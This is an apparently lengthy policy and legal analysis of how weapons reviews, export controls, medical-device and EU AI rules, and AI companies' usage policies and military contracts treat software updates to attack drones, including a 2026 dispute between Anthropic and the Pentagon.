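Every NATO member except the United States and Turkey has joined the protocol and would have to review Fury before buying it. Khachatryan expects American export controls and Anduril's commercial secrecy to keep the buyers' lawyers from seeing the code and the weights. If significant changes need a new review, as the ICRC believes, buyers would face the same problem with each major update. Khachatryan warns that an update could wait for weeks while lawyers trace the origin of new training data. He suggests a joint NATO review team, which would help only if Anduril and the US government let it examine the software.

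### The six updates under three review rules

The table applies three of the thresholds to the small attack drone. "Yes" means that the update needs a new legal review.

| Update | Britain: any change in use or capability | Buchan: material change | US Army: substantial change in intended use or anticipated effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Security patch | No | No | No |
| B. New radio settings against jamming | Disputable | Probably not | Probably not |
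| C. Fix for a timing fault that causes misses | Disputable | Probably not | Probably not |
| D. Retraining to recognise disguised tanks | Yes | Disputable | Disputable |
| E. Adding a new class of target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| F. Removing the operator's confirmation | Yes | Yes | Disputable |

Hardly any lawyer would want to review the security patch, although the word "modified" in Directive 2311.01 and the ICRC guide, taken literally, covers it.

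The radio settings can change where the drone fights, though they look equally harmless. If jamming used to keep the drone out of a town and the new settings let it fly there, it will attack among more civilians than the first reviewers expected. A lawyer could answer that commanders must already consider nearby civilians before each attack.

Whether the timing fix needs a new review depends on what the first reviewers assumed. If they thought the drone would hit moving trucks, the fix only makes their assumption true. If they knew that it missed and barred it from attacking moving vehicles near houses, they would have to look at the new test results before lifting that restriction.

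Lawyers are more likely to disagree about retraining than about any other update. Suppose a drone approved to attack tanks is retrained. One lawyer will argue that the approval still holds because the drone still attacks tanks. Another will reply that the approval depended on how often the old model mistook other things for tanks, and that nobody knows how often the new model does so until engineers have tested it. The second lawyer has the better argument when the kind of mistake changes. A model that has started to mistake school buses for tanks is a bigger legal problem, even if its total number of errors has fallen, than one that raises a few more false alarms over empty fields.

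Under all three rules, an update that adds a new class of target needs a review, but the review could be short or long. If a drone already attacks tanks, adding armoured personnel carriers to its targets raises few new questions. Adding people raises many more, because the law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering and the model would have to recognise them.

The better view is that removing the operator's confirmation changes the drone's intended use and anticipated effects, because the drone will now carry out attacks that an operator would have stopped. But the Army's wording, like the effects test, leaves room for a lawyer to argue that neither has changed. The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 provides a second safeguard. The drone probably fell outside the directive's senior review while a person had to approve each attack, but the update would make it an autonomous weapon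 with no earlier approval to rely on. American officials could still approve it, but a British unit flying the same drone might have to refuse the update, since British doctrine, as Khachatryan describes it, requires a person to positively confirm autonomous strikes on time-critical targets.

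## How do export, medical-device and AI laws treat products that change after release?

Weapons lawyers disagree about how much an update has to change a weapon before it counts as new. Legislators in other fields have written rules on similar questions. Export controls apply to weapons directly and define "development" in some detail. American medical-device law and the EU's AI Act don't govern weapons, but both contain rules for trained models that change after release.

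### "Development" in export controls

Export controls require companies to get a government's permission before sending weapons, or the software and know-how for them, abroad. Many countries base their lists of controlled items on those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states. Its *Munitions List* (2022) defines development as related to "all stages prior to serial production", such as design, prototype testing and pilot production. Production runs from product engineering and manufacture to testing and quality assurance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* has the same two definitions for the US Commerce Department's controls, which mostly cover goods with both civilian and military uses. It also defines "use" as operation, installation, maintenance (checking), repair, overhaul and refurbishing.

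Suppose a factory has built 20,000 of the small attack drones when engineers write new camera firmware to fix the timing fault (update C). Serial production has already begun, so on a literal reading the work comes too late to be development. Loading the firmware onto new drones at the factory looks like production, but when a crew loads the same file onto a drone at the front, it looks like repair, which is part of use. Software that adds a new class of target (update E) is even harder to classify, because none of the words in the definition of "use" means improvement.

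The US State Department's arms export rules, known as ITAR, deal with this gap. Under the definition in *Development, production, and related terms; Basic and applied research*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), development also "includes modification of an existing design". But a product stays in production if the modification only makes it more reliable, easier to maintain or cheaper, or enhances its features. A new version that changes the product's "basic performance or capability" is in development until that version enters production.

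Engineers can therefore do development work on a drone that stays in production. Update E changes what the drone can do, so the new version would go back into development. The timing fix is harder to classify. If officials consider a miss a kind of breakdown, the fix improves reliability and the drone stays in production. If they consider hitting moving trucks a new capability, the fixed version is in development.

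The drafters had factories in mind, since they describe serial production as making an approved, standardised design on an assembly line. Firmware isn't made on an assembly line, so a version that adds a target class might count as "in development" only until someone copies it onto a second drone.

The Commerce Department's rules are stricter on one point. They define "technology" as the information needed to make or use an item, and under a note to that definition, modifying an existing design creates a new item. Information about the modified design then counts as technology for developing or producing the new item. The note has no threshold like Buchan's "material change", so it covers small redesigns as well as large ones.

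### Controls that apply at every stage

Export control lists cover software for equipment already in use, so an exporter gains little by choosing a different label for an update. The Wassenaar Arrangement's lists include software specially designed or modified for the development, production, operation or maintenance of listed equipment. Their entry for technology also covers installation, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. The Arrangement continued to review its lists in 2025, and the UK government's *UK Military List* (2025), dated 16 December, still has nearly the same wording. Military drones are on the UK list, so firmware for operating them is also covered, however long they have been in service.

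Both lists also cover software that lets unlisted equipment perform the military functions of listed equipment. Firmware that turned an unlisted commercial quadcopter into a tank-hunting drone would fall under this entry. Britain adds any "other" software specially designed or modified for military use.

Retrained weights (update D) are harder to classify. The Wassenaar and American definitions of software refer to programs, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as sequences of instructions, whereas weights are numbers that a program reads. Weights might instead count as a "library", which the Wassenaar list defines as a collection of technical information that can improve the performance of equipment. A set of labelled tank pictures could fall under the same entry.

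ITAR goes further by controlling information and help as well as files. The eCFR's *Technical data* covers information required for the design, development, production, operation, repair, testing, maintenance or modification of a weapon, and software directly related to the weapon. It exempts general engineering principles taught in schools and universities. Under *Defense service*, helping a foreign person with any activity on a similar list, from design to destruction, is a controlled service. An American engineer who helped a foreign army with any of the six updates would be providing a controlled service.

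It is less clear whether an AI company provides such a service when its model helps a foreign drone maker. The definition refers to "furnishing of assistance" and doesn't mention automated help. A lawyer could argue that the company furnished the assistance through its model, or that the customer did the work with a general-purpose tool. The State Department proposed a new definition in July 2024 to clarify which military, cyber and intelligence services it controls, but the old text was still in force in June 2026.

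The Commerce Department's controls on technology cover only the part "peculiarly responsible" for reaching a controlled level of performance, so much coding help would probably fall outside them. In the department's example, a product needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Technologies A, B and C together get it to 399 MHz, and adding D and E takes it past 400, so only D and E are controlled. By analogy, general advice on synchronising video with a clock resembles A, while a method for aiming a drone at a moving truck resembles D.

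These export controls depend on who receives the help. If an American company removes the operator's confirmation step from a US Army drone (update F) and no foreign person is involved, it exports nothing and provides no defence service. If the recipient were a foreign army, the same company would in many cases need approval to send even a minor patch for that drone.

### Exemptions for repairs

The main controls apply at every stage, but some exemptions still distinguish between repairing a product and improving it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions for training and military service*, American companies can maintain many unclassified US-made weapons for NATO countries, Australia and Japan without a separate technical assistance agreement. They may inspect, test, calibrate and repair the weapons, but not upgrade them in a way that "enhances the performance or capability".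 Upgrades that improve only reliability or ease of maintenance are allowed. The companies can't hand over source code or software design documents.

A security patch should qualify if the company sends only the finished program, but an update that adds a new target class would not. Retraining a model to recognise disguised tanks probably wouldn't qualify either, because it improves detection, although the army may see it as restoring performance lost to the enemy's disguises. The timing fix raises the same argument about reliability as before.

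The Commerce Department has a narrower exception for software updates. Under the eCFR's *Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)*, a company can send an update without a licence if it only corrects errors, goes to the same recipient as the original, and does not "enhance the functional capacities of the original software". Each update is compared with the software the company lawfully exported, which avoids the moving-baseline problem. However, exporters generally decide for themselves whether an exception applies, and an official may never look at the update.

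### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission before it sells a significantly changed version, which is slow for a model that engineers retrain several times a year. In December 2022 Congress let the agency approve some changes in advance. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, a change consistent with an approved plan needs no supplemental application.

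The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) advises manufacturers on writing such plans for AI. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan has three parts: a list of the changes the manufacturer intends to make, a description of how it will develop, test and introduce them, and an assessment of their likely benefits and risks. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the guidance also covers labelling and quality controls, and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission.

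Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The FDA has cleared a version that finds 180 of 200 bleeds in a set of test scans and raises 64 false alarms on 800 scans without bleeding. The company wants the software to work with two more models of scanner. Its plan has these parts:

- **Change:** retrain the model on scans from the two named scanners, without adding any new diagnosis.
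- **Method:** test it on 1,000 scans from those machines that engineers kept out of training, 200 of which show bleeding. Release it only if it finds at least 180 bleeds and raises no more than 64 false alarms.
- **Impact:** more hospitals could use the software, but retraining might make it worse on the old scanners, so the company will repeat the original test as well.

The first retrained model finds 186 bleeds and raises 60 false alarms on the new scans, and it also passes the original test, so the company can release it without asking the FDA again. A later model finds 190 bleeds but raises 80 false alarms. Some doctors might prefer it because it misses fewer bleeds, but 80 false alarms is over the limit, so the company can't release it under the plan. If engineers train a third model to find skull fractures, the company needs a new submission however well the model performs, because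 the plan didn't include that change.

Under the plan, the company must still judge how many false alarms are acceptable, but it has to do so before it sees any results, while the FDA can still object.

Congress added two limits for devices that the FDA clears by comparison with one already on the market. The U.S. Code requires such a device to remain safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't sell one with a dangerous fault on the promise of fixing it later. The company also has to show that the changed device would remain "substantially equivalent" to the one used for comparison.

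The second limit applies when a company later seeks clearance for another device. Under the U.S. Code, the company must compare the new device with the version of the old one that the FDA cleared or approved before any changes were made under the plan. If the brain-scan software has gone through ten planned updates, the company must compare its successor with the version from before the first update. This prevents the company from using one long series of planned changes as the starting point for another without a new FDA review.

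### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest product rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before release, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must put the system through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. For many high-risk uses, the provider does the assessment itself. Authorities can demand the provider's documents and, in some circumstances, the system's source code.

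A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines it as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Quarterly retraining of the hiring software need not trigger another assessment if the provider planned and documented it from the start. If an employer adapts the software to choose which staff to dismiss, its purpose has changed, and the retraining plan doesn't cover that change.

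Article 43(4) applies the same idea to systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider planned in advance and described in its technical documents don't count as substantial modifications. This is more permissive than the military practice of freezing a model before it goes into service, but the provider must still describe the limits of the learning beforehand.

The Act also makes whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system responsible for it, so the employer in the example would take on the provider's duties even though another company wrote most of the software. Export controls, by contrast, apply mainly to the transfer and the people involved in it.

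If these rules covered the small attack drone, they would handle update F well. Human oversight is one of the high-risk requirements, so removing the operator's confirmation without having planned to would affect compliance, even if the drone kept the same targets and explosive charge. A provider could plan the removal from the start, but would then have to explain in the first assessment how people would still oversee the system.

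The EU AI Act doesn't cover the drone, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "with or without modification". A recognition model sold to civilian customers can fall under the Act, but modifying a version solely for an army's attack drones takes that version outside it.

### What these laws assume

The three systems ask for different information about the people and the product.

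| | Export controls | FDA change plans | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Exporter or provider of the service | Manufacturer | Provider, or whoever substantially modifies the system |
| Who checks | Licensing officials, unless an exemption applies | FDA, before the planned changes | Often the provider, with authorities able to inspect |
| What someone must foresee | What is being sent, to whom and for what purpose | Specific changes, tests and effects | Planned changes and their effect on compliance |

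It is reasonable to assume a known manufacturer for the F-35, whose software comes from a few large contractors, but not for the Russian volunteer firmware, which has competing builds and anonymous programmers. The AI Act's rule would at least make the right person responsible when a soldier edits a drone's firmware in a workshop. But an authority would still have to find out who made the edit, and the drone may be destroyed before anyone investigates.

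A defence ministry can get test results more easily than an outside regulator can, because it can demand them as a condition of buying the weapon. But the ministry also wants the update, and a delay could hurt it in combat, a risk the FDA doesn't face when it makes a company wait another month.

War also makes changes harder to foresee, some more than others. Patients don't try to deceive the brain-scan software, but an enemy will put tyres on its tanks because the drones' software was trained on tanks without them. Engineers can plan to retrain a model against new disguises, but they can't collect test pictures of a disguise that hasn't appeared yet. They can collect pictures of buses, ambulances and hay bales in advance, and set a limit on how often a retrained model may mistake them for tanks. The part of an FDA-style plan that limits such mistakes could therefore work better in wartime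 than the part that measures detections.

An AI company usually knows less about a change than any of these regulators. Suppose a programmer asks its model to shorten a wait from 5.1 seconds to 4.7. The company may not know that the code runs on a drone, that an operator uses those seconds to stop an attack, or that the wait was once ten seconds. It has no approved plan to compare with the request and won't see the test flights. Export controls would require the least information, because their main lists don't depend on how a new version differs from the old one, but the company would still need to know what equipment the code is for and who will receive it.

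## What do AI companies' public usage policies say about updating weapons?

An AI company's usage policy, its published rules on what customers may do with its models, applies to every customer, from a student to a drone factory. How it applies to a weapon in service depends heavily on a few verbs. If the policy bans "developing" weapons, a customer could argue that an update, such as the Patriot's timing fix, is only upkeep. That argument is much harder to make if the policy bans "modifying" weapons, because people can only modify something that already exists.

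### Anthropic's wording since 2024

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published five versions of its usage policy, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. The latest took effect on 12 November 2026. The table compares the main weapons clause in three of the versions. The first row comes from Anthropic's own archived copy of its *Usage Policy* (2024). The second comes from ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, a tracker's copy of the text that the latest version replaced. The third comes from the current edition of the *Usage Policy*.

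| In force from | What customers may not do with weapons |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | "Produce, modify, design, market, or distribute" them |
| September 2025 | "Produce, modify, design, or illegally acquire" them |
| November 2026 | "Develop, produce, modify, design, or test" them |

"Modify" appears in all three versions, so Anthropic had banned changes to existing weapons long before its latest revision. "Develop" was added to this clause last. Its ambiguity matters little there, because a customer who argues that a drone's development ended years ago still has to explain why the new code doesn't modify the drone.

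A second clause in Anthropic's current policy no longer depends on whether the weapon itself is changed. It bans developing or operating software or components for the "testing or operation" of weapons, and gives targeting, fire control (working out where to aim and when to fire) and engagement as examples. A third clause bans putting weapons on drones, vehicles and other unmanned platforms.

Suppose a programmer uses Claude for the timing fix to the small attack drone (update C). The programmer first asks for a test that plays video of a moving truck and checks the aim point, which is software for testing a weapon. The programmer then asks for the corrected guidance code, which modifies the weapon and concerns targeting. If Claude then runs the tests as an agent, the programmer is using it to operate testing software. The 2024 wording plainly banned only the request for guidance code, and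 a customer who wrote only tests could have claimed to be neither modifying nor designing anything.

The definition of a weapon has changed too. In 2024 Anthropic extended its ban on weapons to other systems "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life". The new wording refers to systems that deliver "lethal or destructive force" and includes "retrofitted hardware". The 2024 wording left some doubt about a small interceptor that rams enemy drones, because it kills nobody, but the new wording covers it because its force is clearly destructive. The new wording also covers a commercial quadcopter that soldiers have fitted with a grenade, since that is retrofitted hardware.

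The policy became less strict about selling weapons. The 2024 version banned marketing and distributing them, while the current version bans only illegal sales and transfers. Anthropic also states that its rules don't categorically exclude any industry. A drone manufacturer can therefore use Claude to run payroll, and apparently to write sales brochures, but not to correct a drone's aim.

### Whether the 2026 wording is new

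Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. It attributes the revision partly to new patterns of misuse Anthropic had observed, including in weapons development. IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese report relaying a Verge article, adds that Anthropic had found several attempts to build weapon guidance or control software with Claude.

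"Clarification" is a fair description for most updates. Guidance software is part of a drone, so anyone who rewrote it with Claude in 2025 was already modifying a weapon. The explicit reference to software rules out the argument, which some customers might have tried, that a weapon is only the airframe and the charge. The description fits testing less well. Anthropic could say that testing was always part of design, but neither of the earlier main clauses named it, and someone who checks another company's finished drone isn't designing it. Anthropic's word "most" allows for this exception. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), which announced the previous version, summarised changes on cybersecurity, politics, law enforcement and consumer products but didn't mention the new weapons wording.

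Anthropic also changed how it enforces its policy. Rijo points out that it used to act if it learned of a violation and can now act if it suspects one. This matters for weapon updates because a company that sees a few hundred lines of timing code will rarely have more than a suspicion about where the code will be used. Anthropic can also issue a warning or limit an account instead of suspending it.

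### A verb that Anthropic left out

The weapons section of Anthropic's usage policy doesn't include the word "maintain", although other parts of the policy do. The policy forbids customers to "build, improve, maintain, or contribute to" tools for deceptive campaigns, and to "build, improve, or enhance" the surveillance capabilities of certain systems. A defence contractor could argue that Anthropic deliberately left maintenance out of the weapons section, since it bans maintenance elsewhere.

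The argument is somewhat convincing for a security patch but hardly convincing for a change to targeting. The list of banned activities begins with "this includes", so it isn't complete, and a repair that changes how a weapon aims still modifies the weapon. The drafters may also have written the sections at different times without comparing the verbs, though adding one word would have settled the point.

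The same section contains another limit. It refers to "weapons functionalities of weapons systems" as well as to weapons, which implies that a weapons system has other functions that the ban doesn't cover. This distinction is useful for a warship, where the ban covers the software that launches missiles but presumably not the software that runs the refrigeration. It is less clear for a small attack drone. The text could treat the whole drone as a weapon, so that every change to it is a modification, or as a weapons system, so that only changes to its weapon functions count.

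Anthropic's list of prohibited activities is longer for explosive devices and their "delivery mechanisms", and includes operating, testing and deploying them. This clause may also cover attack drones, since they deliver explosive charges. "Deploy" here seems to mean using the device, rather than issuing a weapon to forces or releasing software.

Anthropic's new rules on machinery make no exception to its weapons ban for software updates. When a model's outputs control a civilian delivery drone without human approval, and people may be present, a qualified person must be able to watch the drone and stop it at any time. The drone must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to the model. If a qualified person reviews code before it runs, Anthropic exempts that code from these requirements but not from the weapons ban, so a programmer can't make a change to an attack drone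 acceptable by reviewing Claude's code first.

### Exceptions for governments

Both the 2024 and the current policy let Anthropic sign contracts that "tailor use restrictions" to certain government customers' public mission and legal powers, if the company thinks the contract and its safeguards are adequate. The clause covers only government customers, so a private drone maker would not qualify on its own. It doesn't list which restrictions can change.

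Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, a help page that predates the 2026 revision, gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what the company might permit. It said the other restrictions would remain, including the one on "the design or use of weapons". Read literally, that phrase leaves out the repair of a weapon in service, which the full policy's "modify" covers. The page was probably meant to summarize the policy, not to narrow it, but a government lawyer would want to know which text governs.

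### OpenAI: development, procurement, or use

OpenAI's weapons clause is much shorter. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use", whether the weapons are conventional or chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive. The *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect that October, contained the same clause.

The three nouns can be read in two ways. They may cover a weapon's whole life, so that any help with an update must be help with either developing the weapon or using it. Or they may name three separate activities that don't include upkeep. The first reading fits the rule's apparent aim better. But a patch that keeps intruders out of a drone's radio neither develops the drone in any ordinary sense nor uses it, and OpenAI's rule has no equivalent of "modify" to make clear whether such a patch is covered.

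Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed both "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples, according to Biddle (2024), in *Experts fear OpenAI quiet deletion of the ban on use of ChatGPT*. A patch for an army's attack drone fell under the ban because it was military, so nobody had to decide whether it also counted as development. OpenAI then deleted "military and warfare" from the examples. In its changelog, OpenAI describes the revision as an effort to be "clearer" and give more guidance on particular services, and doesn't mention the military.

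OpenAI's current policy regains some of that breadth through a separate rule, which prohibits use for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes "without our review and approval". All six updates to an army's drone, including the security patch, serve a national security purpose. The rule depends on who benefits from the work and why, so it applies at any stage of the drone's lifecycle. Unlike the old rule, it allows OpenAI to approve a use.

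An approval may no longer apply after an update. OpenAI says its exceptions apply only to the approved partner, use and conditions. If it approved help with navigation software for a supply robot, and the manufacturer later put the same software on a robot with a machine gun, the use would have changed even though the partner and the code were the same. The policy doesn't require the partner to report such a change, though the written terms of a particular approval might.

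OpenAI is more specific than Anthropic about human control. It bans automating high-stakes actions without human review in sensitive areas, which include national security. Approved customers must also preserve human judgment over high-stakes decisions, "including the use of force". These rules are therefore an obstacle to removing the operator's confirmation from the drone (update F), but not to the other five updates. The ban might not cover update F, because the drone's own software would carry out the attack and OpenAI's model would only have written the code. But the ban applies to "any use for" such automation, which naturally includes writing the code that removes the human check.

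### Google, Meta and DeepSeek

In its 2018 AI Principles, Google made a promise about its own work rather than setting rules for customers. It promised not to "design or deploy" AI in weapons or in other technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. "Deploy" could have covered the release of each new version of a model. The principal-purpose test was less suited to updates, because the result depends on whether the update or the whole weapon is judged. For example, a security patch for a drone is meant to prevent hacking, even though the drone's principal purpose may be to kill.

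In February 2025 Google removed this list. In the revised principles, it promises human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but makes no separate commitment on weapons. The revised principles don't rule out any of the six updates as a category. The promise of human oversight could count against update F, but Google would have to decide how much oversight is appropriate.

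Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4, a family of models it released in 2025 with downloadable weights, is broader. It bans uses related to "military, warfare" and to materials or activities subject to ITAR, the American arms export rules, which also cover work long after a weapon enters service. Meta had already made an exception in November 2024, when it announced that American defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

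The Chinese company DeepSeek went from an equally broad ban to none. Its original licence for the V3 model, released in December 2024, prohibited military use "in any way". A month later it released its R1 model under the MIT License, a standard open-source licence that places no limits on how people use the software. An army could therefore update a drone with R1 without breaking the licence.

### The six updates under the policies

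Llama 4's policy bans all six updates for any military user outside Meta's exception. The original V3 licence also bans all six, while the R1 licence allows them. Google's revised principles don't specifically ban any of them. The other two companies' policies distinguish between updates, and the table gives the wording that decides each case. The OpenAI column is based only on the company's weapons clause and its rule on human review, because its approval rule would ban every update for an unapproved military customer.

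| Update | Anthropic, June 2024 | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Security patch | Unclear: "modify" | Unclear: "modify", "operation" | Unclear: "development", "use" |
| B. New radio settings against jamming | Unclear: "modify" | Unclear: "modify", "operation" | Unclear: "development", "use" |
| C. Fix for a timing fault that causes misses | Banned: "modify" | Banned: "modify", "targeting" | Unclear: "development" |
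| D. Retraining to recognise disguised tanks | Banned: "modify" | Banned: "modify", "targeting" | Unclear: "development" |
| E. Adding a new class of target | Banned: "modify" | Banned: "modify", "targeting" | Probably banned: "development" |
| F. Removing the operator's confirmation | Banned: "modify" | Banned: "modify", "engagement" | Probably banned: "development", "without human review" |

The answers in the two Anthropic columns are identical, which supports the company's description of the changes as clarification, at least for the update itself. The improvements in the longer text concern the work around an update, such as writing tests, which the table doesn't cover.

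The answer for OpenAI is "probably" because "development" could mean a stage that the drone has already left. Under that reading, a company could add people to a drone's list of targets just because the drone is old, which can't be what the drafters intended. A customer has a stronger argument for the timing fix and the retraining. The drone was always supposed to hit trucks and tanks, so the work could count as repair.

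### What stays unclear under a broad ban

The security patch is hard to classify under Anthropic's policy. The policy allows research, testing and tool-building on computer systems with the owner's permission. But this exception is worded as a limit on "this section", the one on breaking into computers, so it doesn't lift the weapons ban. If an army authorises a search for flaws in drones it owns, the search would be lawful hacking but might still count as testing a weapon.

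Radio software raises the question of how directly software must contribute to an attack to count as weapon software. The radio link a pilot uses to steer an attack drone is plainly part of the weapon's operation, but the same radio may also connect a medical evacuation robot. New settings that help both resist jamming are hard to describe as weapon software, but the attack drone would crash without them.

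Shared software, such as the operating system on DevDroid's cargo and combat robots, creates the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose a programmer asks Claude to improve the code that stops the tracks slipping in mud, and the next release installs that code on every type of robot. On a literal reading, the code is now software for operating a weapon. The programmer could avoid this only by splitting a product that the company chose to unify.

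Test pipelines and update tools are one step further from the weapon itself. Anthropic's wording covers a test that checks whether a drone hits a truck. A build server that compiles any code it receives is not obviously a "component" of a weapon, since it could also compile the factory's accounting program. An installer that copies signed files onto drones doesn't alter any function itself, but no update reaches a drone without it. If Claude repaired such an installer, the repair might speed up every later change to the weapon, including changes Claude would have refused to write.

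Neither company's weapons clause mentions training data, and labelling pictures of tanks under camouflage netting involves no weapon code. But the labels determine what the drone attacks, so it would be odd to allow months of labelling while banning the short program that starts the training. Anthropic's ban on "modifying" weapons can be read to cover the labelling if the company knows what the labels are for.

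Command networks fall partly under a separate rule on surveillance. Anthropic bans tracking people or their property without consent and lists "battlefield management" as an example, and its 2024 policy had a similar ban. A new feature that finds enemy vehicles for a network like Ukraine's Delta could therefore be prohibited as surveillance even if lawyers agreed that the network wasn't a weapon.

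### The case for narrow wording and the case for broad wording

OpenAI gave the main argument for narrow wording when it dropped "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses. EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes ‘Military and Warfare’ Usage Ban Wording* quotes the company as saying it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. It was unclear whether the old ban on military uses would have allowed this work. The tools help hospitals and power companies regardless of who pays for them, so a rule based on the customer could block work that few people object to.

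Similarly, many attack drones run open-source flight software that farmers and surveyors also use. A volunteer who fixes a bug in the public code improves all of these drones. If the ban covered everything that ends up operating a weapon, the volunteer would have to stop using Claude or stop contributing.

Some updates also make a weapon less dangerous to bystanders. The timing fix stops the drone from striking the road behind a truck, where somebody else may be standing. A security patch makes it harder for an enemy to take control of the drone. An army that can't get help with these changes may keep flying the faulty version or turn to a model such as R1 that has no restrictions.

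Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, argued for broad restrictions in IBTimes UK's *Why Is Tech Giant OpenAI Weakening Firm's Stance Against Business With Militaries?*. She called it "disingenuous" to contribute to "warfighting platforms" while claiming no part in developing or using weapons. Her point applies well to updates that maintain a drone's radio link, help it navigate under jamming and protect it from hacking. A drone with these updates will carry out more attacks, and the programmers who wrote them contributed to those attacks even if none of them worked on the targeting code.

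Broad wording also requires fewer judgments. A company with a narrow ban has to decide whether a change improves a weapon or only repairs it, which is hard even for weapons lawyers who have the test results. Under a ban on modifying weapons, the company only needs to know that the thing being changed is a weapon.

The disagreement is partly about what a usage policy is for. A company that doesn't want its models to take part in killing has a reason to refuse even the security patch, because the patch keeps a weapon in use. A company that mainly wants to prevent particular harms, such as attacks that no person has approved, has little reason to refuse the patch but a strong reason to refuse update F. Anthropic's weapons section fits the first aim better, since it bans changes to targeting whether they make the drone more careful or less. OpenAI's rules on human review are closer to the second.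 Neither company makes clear whether the security patch is allowed. This mainly affects customers who try to comply, because a customer willing to hide what the code is for doesn't need a precise rule.

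## Do AI companies' military contracts cover weapon updates?

The Pentagon negotiates its own terms with AI companies, and those terms can replace much of a public usage policy. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought publicly over the terms for mass surveillance and for weapons that attack without a person's approval. Their dispute didn't involve ordinary updates to weapons in service, and the published part of OpenAI's contract doesn't mention such updates.

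### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025). The Pentagon was already using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work. Claude Gov's special usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

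That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier in a memorandum ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into any department contract for AI services.

In late February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it didn't, he would label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), Amodei (2026) agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he wrote that today's models are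 not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets.

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had not affected any government mission.

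The Pentagon applied the supply chain risk label to Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the label didn't meet the requirements of the first law. In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the label under the second law, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would rehear the case.

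Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that the military had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By then, users of Maven, the military's targeting and intelligence system, had access to OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

### What Anthropic's exception would have covered

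Anthropic's weapons exception, as Amodei and the California court describe it, would have allowed most updates. After the first five updates to the small attack drone, a person still approves every attack, so none of these updates produces a fully autonomous weapon. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy". Anthropic's public policy bans customers from modifying weapons, but the company was apparently willing to let the Pentagon do so in most cases.

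Update F, which removes the operator's confirmation, is different because it produces the kind of weapon Amodei described. Even then, a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the exception covered only a weapon that runs on Claude, and that a programmer who used Claude to delete the confirmation step was writing software, not conducting autonomous warfare.

Amodei's reason for the exception doesn't fully answer that argument. A model that chooses targets during a battle can make a mistake nobody has time to catch. If the same model writes guidance code, engineers can review and test it before any drone carries it. Unreliability is therefore a stronger reason to keep Claude from running a weapon than to keep it from helping to update one.

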